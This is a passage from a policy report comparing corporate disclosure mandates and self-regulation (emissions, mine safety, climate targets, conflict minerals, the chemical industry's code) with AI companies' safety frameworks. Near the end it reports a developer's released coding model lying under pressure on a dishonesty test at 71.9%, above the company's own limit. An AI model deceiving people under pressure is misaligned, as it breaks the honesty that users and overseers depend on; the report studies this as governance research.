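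| Tomar | US industrial sites, mostly those emitting over 25,000 tons a year | Canadian sites | Emissions down 7.9% | No significant change in gross margins, but more capital spending |
| Chen and colleagues | Chinese companies in two stock indexes | Companies outside the mandate | Less sulphur dioxide and wastewater in the most affected cities | Profitability down |

None of these rules required anyone to pollute less or run a safer mine, so even modest changes are notable. The mine and British results are also odd because the figures were already public, and in Grossman and Milgrom's theory, moving a public fact from one document to another should change nothing. Apparently it matters a good deal how easily people come across the information. More than two-thirds of the British companies had also been sending emissions data to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a voluntary scheme with no binding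 standards. Downar and colleagues suggest that disclosure had unravelled only partway before 2013, and that the mandate forced it to continue.

### Did investors notice?

The best evidence that investors noticed these reports comes from mine safety. When a company reported an imminent danger order in an SEC filing, mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the regulator's website. Socially responsible funds reacted especially strongly. The median share-price reaction was also 1.4 percentage points worse when the order appeared in both places. Investors routinely read SEC filings, but many may not have known that the safety website existed.

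*Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures* reports, by contrast, that share prices did not react to the safety incidents coal companies had to disclose in their periodic reports, and that the evidence on fatal accidents was mixed. This result and the earlier one could both be right, because a notice about one grave danger is harder to miss than a table deep in a quarterly report. But if investors ignored the tables, investor pressure can't explain all of the improvement in safety. Perhaps some executives disliked having a list of injuries in a report they had to certify under Sarbanes-Oxley.

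Tomar found no strong sign of pressure from investors. Share prices of companies with high and low emissions moved together around the day the EPA released its data. When the agency was drafting the programme, it received 766 letters about the section on burning fuel, and none came from investors. The cuts were also not significantly larger in states where more people believed that humans cause climate change.

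Of the two American cases, only the mine records appeared in documents that investors already read. The emissions figures were listed by facility on an environmental agency's website, and Tomar needed 50 to 100 hours to match the facilities to their parent companies, which few fund managers would do. In a blog post about the research, Tomar (2023) accepted that a climate rule the SEC was then considering might work through investors after all.

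### Learning from the plant next door

Tomar found that managers used the reports to compare themselves with their peers, which he calls benchmarking. According to SMU Cox, his university's business school, he had expected instead to find pressure from outsiders such as investors and environmental groups.

Suppose a cement plant emits 900,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year and has a local rival of about the same size (the numbers are invented). The plant's manager knows roughly how much cement the rival sells. Once the EPA publishes the rival's emissions, say 750,000 tons, the manager learns that the rival makes about the same amount of cement with a sixth less carbon dioxide. The reports often cover individual boilers and furnaces, so they also give the manager some idea of where the difference comes from.

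Sites that turned out to be dirtier than their peers cut emissions the most, as they should have if benchmarking explains the cuts. But dirty sites might have improved anyway as they replaced old equipment. Tomar used the delay in publication to separate the two explanations. During 2012, managers could see one another's emissions for 2010 but not yet for 2011. A site's position relative to its peers in 2010 predicted how much it cut in 2012, and its position in 2011 did not. Equipment replacement alone should have produced the reverse, because the 2011 figures better reflected each site's current emissions. This is the most convincing of his tests, and it uses only American sites, so it doesn't depend on Canada being a good comparison.

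His other tests point the same way but are weaker:

- The spread of emissions within an industry narrowed by 20% or 31%, depending on the measure.
- Sites whose owners often looked up rivals' financial filings cut emissions by 7.4 percentage points more than other sites did. The result is statistically significant only in a larger data set that identifies companies correctly about 60% of the time.
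- Sites moved towards the industrial processes of their cleaner peers and away from those of dirtier ones. Tomar had no Canadian data on processes, so this could be a general trend.

Kolt and colleagues similarly predicted that AI developers would adopt one another's best practices once they could see them. Tomar's result makes that prediction more believable, but conditions are less favourable in AI. Every industrial site reports emissions in tons, while AI companies choose many of their own tests, so two companies' results on biological weapons may not measure the same thing. Organisations that score AI companies against each other are trying to create a common scale. Copying can also lower standards, as it seems to have done in accounting before 2002.

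### The part played by governments

A manager can learn from benchmarking that a cut is possible, but still needs a reason to pay for it. Some cuts save enough fuel to pay for themselves. Tomar also found that sites in states whose senators had supported climate bills cut their emissions by about 5% more, which suggests that some companies hoped to prevent a stricter law. The threat can't have been very strong, since the chances of a national carbon price had faded before the first figures came out. States with such senators also differ from others in ways that may affect emissions, so the larger cuts may have other causes.

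Regulators' use of the reports to take action against the worst performers doesn't explain the changes in conduct well. Public authorities already had the figures for the mines and the British companies, and the EPA had taken no enforcement action under the American emissions programme.

The American programme also gives some idea of what happens when companies measure their emissions but the public can't see the results. In 2010 and 2011, sites were collecting data that the EPA had not yet published, and Tomar found no significant fall in emissions. The 95% confidence interval for one of his more precise estimates runs from a 3.1% fall to an 11% rise, which is compatible with a small early fall but not with one as large as the later drop. He had to estimate emissions before 2010 from carbon monoxide records, so this result is less certain than the main one. It is still a reason to doubt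 that confidential reports, like the risk summaries that AI developers send to California, will change much unless the office receiving them acts on them.

China may be different. Profits fell there along with pollution, so shareholders probably weren't the ones demanding change. HKUST describes the reports as a tool that government watchdogs and campaigners could use to pressure companies, but citywide figures can't show whether officials, campaigners or the companies' own managers caused the drop in pollution.

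### Reasons to discount the numbers

In self-reported data, a company that underreports its emissions looks the same as one that has cut them. American sites certify their own figures, and independent verification isn't required. The EPA runs electronic checks and can fine a site up to $37,500 a day for a false report, but it has never imposed such a fine, so the threat may not deter many companies. To address the possibility of underreporting, Tomar uses carbon monoxide records from a separate reporting system. Emissions estimated from those records also fell after 2012, so a cheating company would have had to falsify both sets of data.

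The British result is more reliable because accredited outsiders verify the emissions figures. The European trading scheme has this check because companies must hold permits for their emissions, which gives them a financial reason to understate them. Jouvenot and Krueger studied the same British mandate using voluntary reports and outside estimates, and Tomar gives their result as a 12% reduction. The studies covered different companies, so the gap between 12% and 8% doesn't measure exaggeration, but the verified 8% is the better figure to rely on. In the mine study, citations issued by government inspectors provide a check on the injuries reported by mine operators, and both fell by similar amounts.

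Companies can also move emissions somewhere the reports don't cover. In Tomar's data, the cuts came mainly from industries that can't easily move abroad, such as cement, which is evidence against offshoring. Downar and colleagues had data only on European sites, so they can't rule out shifts to other continents. Their measure would also have recorded a cut if a company had shut down its own generator and bought electricity instead.

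Both studies left out power plants. Yang, Muller and Liang, in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, found that power plants in the American programme reduced their emission rates by 7%. But companies that owned both reporting and non-reporting plants shifted some of their emissions to the plants that didn't have to report. Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, similarly objects that the mine rule can't secure safety across the industry while it covers only owners registered with the SEC.

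Companies may also neglect whatever they don't have to report. China later required some companies to disclose what they spent on reducing poverty. Jiang, Kang and colleagues found in *The Externalities of Mandatory ESG Disclosure* that these companies spent significantly more on poverty reduction but also polluted more, especially if they were short of money or faced strong competition. An AI developer with a limited safety budget could respond the same way if a law required it to report on only some risks.

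The British effect didn't last, either. The companies kept their emissions down for the first two years, but then the gap between them and other European companies closed. They may have run out of cheap improvements or found that nobody was paying attention any more. Large companies elsewhere in the EU had to start publishing environmental information for 2017, which may have helped them catch up, but the gap had begun to close before then. The American reduction was still present when Tomar extended the data to 2016.

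Finally, a company that discovers it is better than average may relax. Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007) saw a similar effect in an experiment with Californian households. When they told people how much electricity their neighbours used, heavy users cut back but light users began to use more. Adding a smiling face to the light users' message removed the increase. Some of the narrowing that Tomar found could have come from clean sites relaxing their efforts. Total emissions fell, so any increase at clean sites was smaller than the cuts at dirtier ones, but convergence on an industry's average won't necessarily improve its best performers.

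### Wider evidence and Europe's retreat

Broader research also suggests that mandates affect behaviour. *The Effects of Mandatory ESG Disclosure Around the World* (Krueger, Sautner and colleagues, 2021) compared countries' rules on environmental, social and governance (ESG) reporting. After reporting became mandatory, damaging incidents became less likely, and reporting improved most at companies with poor ESG records. Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2021) reviewed the literature on sustainability reporting and expected mandates to change what companies do as well as what they publish, but stressed that much depends on how governments write and enforce the standards.

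The EU has nevertheless cut back its reporting mandate, mainly because companies complained about the cost. Its 2022 directive on sustainability reporting would eventually have covered about 50,000 companies. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed removing around 80% of them. The final law, which governments approved in February 2026, went further and applies only to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in annual turnover. Those companies will probably report less detail too, since the EU's advisers on the standards recommended cutting the mandatory data points by 61%. Outside reviewers will still check the reports, but the EU has dropped its plan to move to a stricter review.

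## Climate targets, conflict-minerals reports and the chemical industry's code

The emissions and mine-safety rules specified what companies had to count and where to publish it. Many other schemes leave more of the judgement to the company. Businesses choose their own climate targets and report whether they met them. American manufacturers that have to trace certain minerals can report that they could not trace them. For more than a decade, members of the main American chemical trade association graded their own progress in following the association's code. The AI companies' voluntary safety frameworks are more like these schemes than like the emissions rules.

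### Climate targets that fell due in 2020

Finnair, Finland's national airline, had an emissions target for 2020. When that year came, its financial statements didn't mention the target, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The airline had instead set new targets for 2025 and 2045.

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies that had reported a 2020 emissions target to the Carbon Disclosure Project. It included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's direct emissions, or of the emissions from the energy it bought. Together the companies directly emitted about 5% of the world's greenhouse gases.

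| What happened to the target | Companies | Share | Companies that issued a press release on the outcome | Companies whose outcome made the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Missed | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

The companies graded themselves, so "met" means a company reported meeting its target. A target "disappeared" if the company had not met it and stopped mentioning it before the final results were due, but kept reporting to the project.

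The disappeared targets are the hardest to interpret. Some companies had replaced a 2020 target with a more ambitious one for a later year, and the group as a whole cut emissions by about as much as the companies that met their targets. But these companies had also been more likely to fall behind schedule. Where the target was a cut in total tons, the researchers could calculate the result from published emissions, and they found that 63.2% would have missed. If that rate held for all 320, about 290 companies in the sample missed their targets, more than three times as many as reported a miss. The pandemic doesn't explain the disappearances, since only 15% of them happened in 2020.

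Of the 88 companies that missed a target, the researchers found sustainability reports for 78, and only 26 of those acknowledged the miss. All three companies whose failures made the news had admitted them first. Shares in two of them, FedEx and Kraft Heinz, fell by 4.2% and 5.8% in the days around the articles, after adjusting for the market, and both companies faced shareholder proposals on the environment the following year. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they resemble those of companies that warned investors about weak accounting controls and then fared worse than companies that had kept quiet.

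Across the whole sample, Jiang and colleagues found no significant penalty for missing a target, whether in share prices, media sentiment, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals. With only 88 admitted failures, they could have overlooked a small penalty. Announcing the targets had brought better media sentiment and higher environmental ratings. In the terms of the misreporting condition, the fine *F* was zero and the lost reputation *R* was close to zero, and a company could avoid even that small risk without lying if it simply stopped mentioning the target.

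Companies with more media coverage of their emissions met their targets more often and dropped them less often. Public attention may therefore help, as Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen's account of aspirational talk would predict, though well-covered companies probably differ from others in many ways. More targets disappeared in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure, which is surprising because mandatory emissions reporting seems to reduce emissions. Perhaps companies under closer scrutiny would rather drop a target than miss it, or perhaps companies elsewhere overstate their success.

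The study also has some evidence on how the norm changed. Companies that set their targets in later years tended to have worse environmental records. Jiang and colleagues suggest that these companies had noticed that nobody was held to account, and made promises they may not have intended to keep. Another explanation is that the most committed companies set their targets first. Either way, the number of companies with targets was a poor guide to how seriously companies took those targets.

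Investors may distinguish serious promises from empty ones, but their reaction doesn't encourage companies to make serious ones. Jiang, Kim and Lu's *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (2025), a later paper with a much larger sample, found that share prices fell when companies announced targets. Prices fell more when the announcement was more credible, and the companies whose shares fell most went on to cut emissions more. Shareholders apparently expected real cuts to cost money. Jiang, Kim and Lu think companies set such targets anyway because they expect climate regulation to make the cuts worthwhile later, and because some executives' pay depends on environmental goals.

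When a company drops a promise openly, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its commitment to pause development unilaterally, critics can at least respond. The researchers found no media coverage of any of the 320 climate targets that disappeared.

### How "undeterminable" became an acceptable answer

Tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold are used in phones, cars and jet engines, and trade in them has helped to fund armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). The Dodd-Frank Act, which also created the mine-safety rule, required the SEC to make companies report on their use of these "conflict minerals". Buying the minerals stayed legal, but Congress hoped that publicity would reduce the armed groups' income. Kavanagh points out in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says* that a company that discovers its purchases supported the conflict faces no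 sanction and only has to report it.

A company whose products need any of the four minerals first makes a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry", usually by surveying its suppliers. If the minerals may have come from the DRC or a neighbouring country, and may not be scrap, the company must then carry out due diligence to find out where they came from, who handled them and whether armed groups benefited.

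The SEC expected that many companies wouldn't know at first. Its 2012 rule let them describe products as "DRC conflict undeterminable" for two years, or four years for smaller companies. After that, they would have to list any product that they had not found to be "DRC conflict free". The deadline never had its intended effect:

1. In April 2014, shortly before the first reports were due, an appeals court ruled on a challenge by manufacturers. It upheld most of the rule but decided that forcing companies to say their products had not been found conflict free violated their right to free speech.
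2. The SEC's staff responded that companies needn't use any of the labels. A company would need an outside audit only if it chose to call its products conflict free.
3. In April 2017, after the final judgment, the staff added that they would not recommend enforcement against companies that left out the description of their due diligence altogether.

GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024) notes that the staff's position doesn't bind the SEC's commissioners, who could still take action. But the relief, which was meant to be temporary, was still in effect in May 2026, according to the law firm Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026).

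Companies were supposed to be able to answer that they couldn't tell whether their products were conflict free only for a limited time, but the option became permanent without anyone deciding that it was good enough. The incentives also changed, because a company has to pay for an audit if it claims its products are conflict free but not if it says it can't tell. Even a company with good reason to think its supply chain is clean may therefore prefer to say it can't tell.

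Many companies that file conflict-minerals reports cannot confirm where their minerals came from. Among those that carried out due diligence, the share was 67% in 2015 (GAO, 2016), 44% in 2020 (GAO, *Conflict Minerals*, 2021), 53% in 2022, according to GAO's next-to-last review, and 62% in 2023. These are estimates from samples of filings, and the 2023 figure could be off by as much as ten percentage points, so the apparent rise since 2020 may be partly noise. But nine years of reporting clearly didn't solve the problem. Only 15% of the companies that did due diligence in 2023 said they could tell whether their minerals had benefited armed groups, and all of those companies reported that the minerals had not.

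Companies often genuinely do not know where their minerals came from. A manufacturer may have a thousand suppliers in many tiers, and in 2023 about 43% of companies complained of incomplete or inaccurate survey answers. Smelters process minerals from many mines and treat their sources as commercial secrets, so even the organisations that audit them may not tell a manufacturer which countries its metal came from. A company that tried hard to trace its minerals and failed can file much the same report as one that barely tried, which makes it difficult for a regulator to tell them apart.

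The reports have had some effect. The share of companies that reached a preliminary conclusion about origin rose from 49% in 2015 to 63% in 2023, mostly because more of them acknowledged that their minerals might come from the region. Industry representatives told GAO that the rule had encouraged companies to trace their supplies, and one company reported dropping every smelter that didn't meet an audit programme's standards. Meanwhile, the number of companies filing fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022, then rose slightly. Mergers may explain some of the decline, but people in the industry also told GAO that some companies thought enforcement was unlikely.

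Congress intended the rule to reduce violence, but GAO found no evidence that it had. In the areas the rule probably affected most, violence spread around small gold mines. Gold is easier to smuggle than the other three minerals, and armed groups have increasingly fought over it. For an average affected territory with gold mines, the chance of a violent event in a given month was 43% to 95% higher than before the law. The SEC disputed some of GAO's methods. GAO also identified the affected areas partly by a mining ban that the Congolese president imposed for six months from September 2010, so the estimate may include harm done by the ban. The rule is still a clear case of means-ends decoupling, because most companies followed the required procedure without evidence that it reduced violence. An estimated 97% of companies that filed in 2023 carried out the first-stage inquiry, and nearly all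 that went further followed an international framework for the additional work.

### Responsible Care and its members' pollution

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole chemical industry, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30% to 14%. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with a code called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt.

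The chemical industry's code contained more than 100 management practices but set no limit on pollution. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, give the example of a requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could satisfy by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outside party had to check the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

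King and Lenox tested whether the gentle approach worked. They took the toxic releases that 3,606 American chemical plants reported to the EPA from 1987 to 1996, weighted them by toxicity, and compared each plant's releases with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

Chemical companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of the industry's programme. Those companies also had the most to learn from the code, so their membership alone doesn't count against it. But members improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole improved faster after 1990, while members improved no faster than before, so the acceleration came from companies outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a "smoke screen" that made good and bad performers look alike, which relieved the bad ones of outside pressure.

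The evidence of harm was inconclusive. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. They also acknowledged that members may have reported their releases more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger pointed out further problems. The stricter test depended on the few companies that joined or left during the period, and used unreliable production data. More fundamentally, companies choose whether to join, so the code will look worse than it is if those that find it hardest to cut pollution are the keenest to join.

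They dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. Suppose Dow Chemical comes under pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care now costs the company less because it has to make those improvements anyway. It may therefore sign up, which makes its Louisiana plant a member too. The Louisiana plant's own pollution played no part in that decision. If many plants like it pollute more after joining than similar non-members, the code is a more plausible cause. The method assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey doesn't help it clean up the Louisiana plant, which may not always be true.

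An early draft, covering 1988 to 2001, found that membership did not reduce pollution per employee on average, and that in several variants of the analysis it raised toxic air pollution per employee by 7% to 9%. The version published in 2013 used more plants and reported a larger effect. Members' toxicity-weighted pollution was 15.9% higher than that of equivalent non-members, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. The estimate evidently depends on the data and the method, so the 15.9% figure doesn't deserve much weight. But neither the draft nor the published version found that the code reduced members' pollution on average, and King and Lenox's study didn't either.

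The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found better results for safety: membership made accidents less likely. Their paper, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, studied accidents serious enough that companies had to report them to the workplace-safety regulator. One plausible reason for the result is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and is impossible to hide. Accidents cost the American chemical industry $3 billion to $5 billion a year, so its managers already wanted to prevent them and could use whatever the code taught them. Pollution mostly harms other people. As King and Lenox observe, it hurts the industry only by damaging the industry's reputation, which a trade association can also protect with public relations.

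### Adding outside certification

The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, changed the programme after this criticism. In 2002 its spokesman Terry Yosie told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*) that a "modernized management system" had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required third-party verification. From 2005 every member needed independent certification and could no longer rely on its chief executive's signature alone, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

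King believes the research with Lenox helped to bring this about, though King is not a neutral judge of its influence. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King cites a federal report that credited their work with directly helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. The two pollution studies can't show whether certification helped, because their data end in 1996 and 2001.

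Outside certification will probably bring only a partial improvement. It addresses the gap between policy and practice by making it harder for a company to claim a management system it doesn't have. But a company can still satisfy a certifier by setting goals, training staff and holding reviews, even if the goals are easy to reach. Certifying results rather than management systems would require a standard for pollution itself, which the original code never had.

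### When companies follow through

Despite these cases, self-regulation sometimes works. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined when companies keep their commitments to regulate themselves, using data on American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had committed to police themselves under an EPA policy that offered lower penalties to companies that found, disclosed and corrected their own violations.

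Plants were more likely to follow through under two conditions:

- Regulators kept both the plant and its competitors under heavy surveillance.
- The plant made its commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions.

These findings are compatible, even though inspectors are threatening too, because different things prompted the commitments. A company that signs up because a regulator has just threatened it may want only to make the threat go away, and signing achieves that. A company that signs up unprompted is more likely to have wanted to improve, and regular inspections then keep its managers from letting the effort lapse. Monitoring its competitors as well presumably reassures the company that they can't save money by doing less.

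Plants with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. Short and Toffel therefore concluded that self-regulation can use a company's willingness to behave well, but can't replace enforcement that deters bad behaviour. This fits Responsible Care, which attracted the dirtier companies and did little to check whether they followed the code.

The American nuclear industry had a stricter arrangement. Its self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspected plants against its own standards, and a government regulator had the power to close them. King and Lenox report that the institute twice passed its findings to the regulator, which in one case carried out an inspection and ordered a shutdown. According to the book they rely on, the institute was highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The industry had advantages few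 others share, including a small number of companies and limited competition between them.

The pledge AI companies made at Seoul to publish safety frameworks carried no penalties, so it met Short and Toffel's condition about threats reasonably well. It was much further from meeting their condition about surveillance. Clean Air Act inspectors could visit a plant and compare its conduct with a detailed legal standard, but in 2024 no regulator routinely did this at AI laboratories.

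## Twelve companies' safety frameworks after the Seoul summit

The Seoul pledge of May 2024 was the second set of public promises that governments had collected from AI companies in less than a year. In July 2023, seven companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting publicly on what they could do, but not writing safety frameworks.

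Anthropic published the first safety framework, OpenAI followed before the end of 2023, and Google DeepMind released its own on May 17, 2024. At the Seoul summit that same month, other companies promised to publish frameworks too. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) noted in an update to the *International AI Safety Report* that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve.

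The Seoul pledge also reached companies that had stayed out of the White House commitments, including Elon Musk's xAI (Fortune, 2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) names six companies that signed in Seoul but did not publish a framework, including France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba neither signed nor published a framework, and none of the twelve companies is Chinese. A developer that follows its framework therefore still competes with capable rivals that have none.

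### Scoring the White House pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looks for evidence that the sixteen White House signatories kept their commitments. It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company scores a point if documents it published by the end of 2024 show that it met the indicator.

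The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models. Membership itself probably raised their scores, since two of the indicators concern a forum for sharing information.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. Their average score for this was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

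The study scores companies on public evidence, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a company did little. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights from theft. Some signatories also barely develop models, so they had few weights to protect. High scores are ambiguous too, because a company might have done the same things without the pledge.

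The pledges were loosely written. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, so a company that stayed behind the leaders had arguably promised very little. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best.

Companies wrote more about securing model weights once they had frameworks. By December 2025, according to METR, eleven of the twelve frameworks covered it, including those of Meta, Cohere and Nvidia, three companies that Wang and colleagues had given a score of zero. The detail varied widely. Amazon spent nearly three pages on security and named its encryption standards, while xAI said little more than that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards".

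### How much the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues assessed the twelve frameworks at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving more credit for a firm commitment than for a phrase like "we may consider". The median company scored 18% overall. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33%, and Cohere last with 8%.

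They also calculated that a company that adopted the best practice any of the twelve had on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median score.

| Part of the framework | Median company | All the best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

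The gap is widest in governance. Only G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had a formal management committee for AI risk, and only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for its framework. Banks and nuclear plants have long used such arrangements, so AI companies could presumably adopt them now. In risk analysis, however, even the combined best practices scored only 39%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods may not exist yet. No company stated how likely a severe harm would have to be before it became unacceptable.

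The 54% may be harder to reach than it looks. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from outside the five leading developers. A company whose models are unlikely to become dangerous soon can more easily write a strict rule, because it may never have to follow that rule.

The scores are low partly because the standard was deliberately demanding, and the ranking depends on what the reviewers chose to reward. They put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, while the watchdog AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The reviewers took each text at face value, giving xAI 75% for its commitments to disclose risks publicly although it had released its Grok 4 model without a model card.

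### What changed at Google DeepMind and xAI

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were assessing them, which made it possible to compare versions. Google DeepMind replaced version 2.0 with version 3.0 in September 2025. xAI replaced a February 2025 draft with a finished framework that August. Some of the wording became noticeably weaker:

| Company and subject | Earlier version | Later version |
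|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: revising a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) | "will be updated through red-teaming" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind: AI that speeds up AI research | "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind: monitoring after release | Four listed sources of evidence | "post-market monitoring" |
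| Google DeepMind: who oversees decisions | Three named councils | "appropriate governance function" |
| xAI: warning the police of an imminent threat | A commitment to notify them "immediately" | "we may notify" |
| xAI: outside experts | A commitment to let them test safeguards | xAI "may" show them unredacted documents |

Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance, and that version 3.0 explained its risk assessments in more detail. But the new phrase "historical rates" specifies neither a multiple nor a period, whereas an outsider could have tried to check the earlier threshold, a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI research.

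Version 3.1, published in April 2026, made the framework stricter in two ways, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. It added "tracked capability levels", which trigger assessments and safeguards before a model reaches the critical level. It also raised the security standard for misuse risks, with new measures against insiders and well-funded criminals or other non-state groups.

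xAI's changes also went in both directions. xAI's draft framework (2025) had left the limits for malicious use as placeholders, such as "X% (e.g. 15%)". xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), the August version, set two real ones. Before release, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on a public test called MASK. Numbers like these were rare, and METR noted that xAI and Magic, a small developer of coding models, relied on quantitative tests much more than most other companies did.

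### xAI's honesty limit

MASK measures whether a model lies under pressure. The tester puts the model in a situation that rewards a lie, then asks about the same fact in a neutral setting to find out what the model "believes". If the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it under pressure, the answer counts as dishonest. xAI's limit was lenient, since a model that lied on 49% of the questions would pass.

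xAI published the limit on August 20, 2025. Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported that a new coding model had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI released it anyway. The card attributed the high rate partly to safety training that teaches the model to answer everything except clearly harmful requests. Because xAI intended the model for coding and did not expect wide use as a general assistant, it said, the results "do not currently pose serious concerns". The same card noted that people could use the model as a general-purpose chatbot.

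Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, noticed the breach and pointed out in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that xAI had not directly acknowledged it. The Information reported the story the week California's governor signed SB 53, and quoted Stein-Perlman's complaint that xAI was breaking its policy "quietly". xAI could have cited a passage in its framework that allows releases whose benefits outweigh the risk shown by a particular test. The card did not mention that passage, and the example xAI gave in the passage was a model given only to trusted users.

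The number made the breach easy to find, because an outsider only had to compare two of xAI's documents. xAI itself published the result that revealed the breach, so it followed the norm of reporting while breaking the rule that the report was supposed to support. Detection had little consequence for xAI, which received critical coverage but no fine, because SB 53 was not yet in force.

Later models stayed under the limit, though at first only narrowly. Grok 4 had scored 43%. In November 2025 the two versions of Grok 4.1 scored 49% and 46%, according to The Decoder. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported 27% on a modified version of the test. xAI thought the improvement might have come from the model being better at following instructions.

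xAI later removed the limit from its published framework. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), written in December to comply with SB 53, kept both numbers, but the next version, from June (xAI, 2026), omits them, along with a list of results that the company might publish. In the new text, xAI instead says it will release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Grok 4.20 had passed comfortably in April, so xAI doesn't seem to have removed the limit because its main model was about to break it. But another specialised model might have exceeded the limit, which could now have led to a fine under SB 53. xAI may also still have limits that it doesn't publish, since the June text borrows heavily from the EU's code, under which companies are meant to define measurable levels of risk.

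xAI went on testing for honesty after it dropped the limit, and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, still includes MASK. The company still reports the measurement but has no published rule about what follows from a bad result.

### How competitor clauses work

The Frontier Model Forum, in a report on how its members set their limits, describes quite different versions of the competitor clause.

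OpenAI's clause lets it reduce its safeguard requirements if another company has verifiably released a similarly capable system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that the reduction won't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic's framework at the time had a similar clause.

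Meta's version affects whether its strictest rules apply at all. Its critical threshold covers models that would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophic scenarios, judged partly by comparison with other companies' frontier models. Once a rival releases a model that enables such a scenario, an equally dangerous Meta model would no longer meet the threshold, so Meta would not have to waive a safeguard.

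The Forum quotes an older Google DeepMind text in which the company's adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". According to Stelling and colleagues, version 3.0 also allows Google DeepMind to justify releasing a model by how little risk it adds relative to competitors, which version 2.0 did not. The older wording was broader in one way, because it made the whole framework conditional on what others did.

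A clause of this kind can raise risk step by step even if everyone follows it. Suppose two companies take turns releasing models, and each allows itself 5% more risk than the other's last release. Set the risk of the starting model at 100 (all the numbers are invented). The first release may reach 105 and the second 110.25. After ten releases the risk is

100 × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 163

Risk is now 63% higher, and neither company has broken its own rule. If both had measured against the starting model, the limit would have stayed at 105. In practice the increase would be harder to notice, because nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe to within 5%.

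OpenAI's conditions rule out this spiral because they would require each company to stay safer than the other, which is impossible. The conditions could still let a careful company move part of the way towards a careless one, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. Meta's wording doesn't require it to stay safer than its rival. Under either clause, the rival used for comparison could be a developer with no framework.

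### The case for flexible limits

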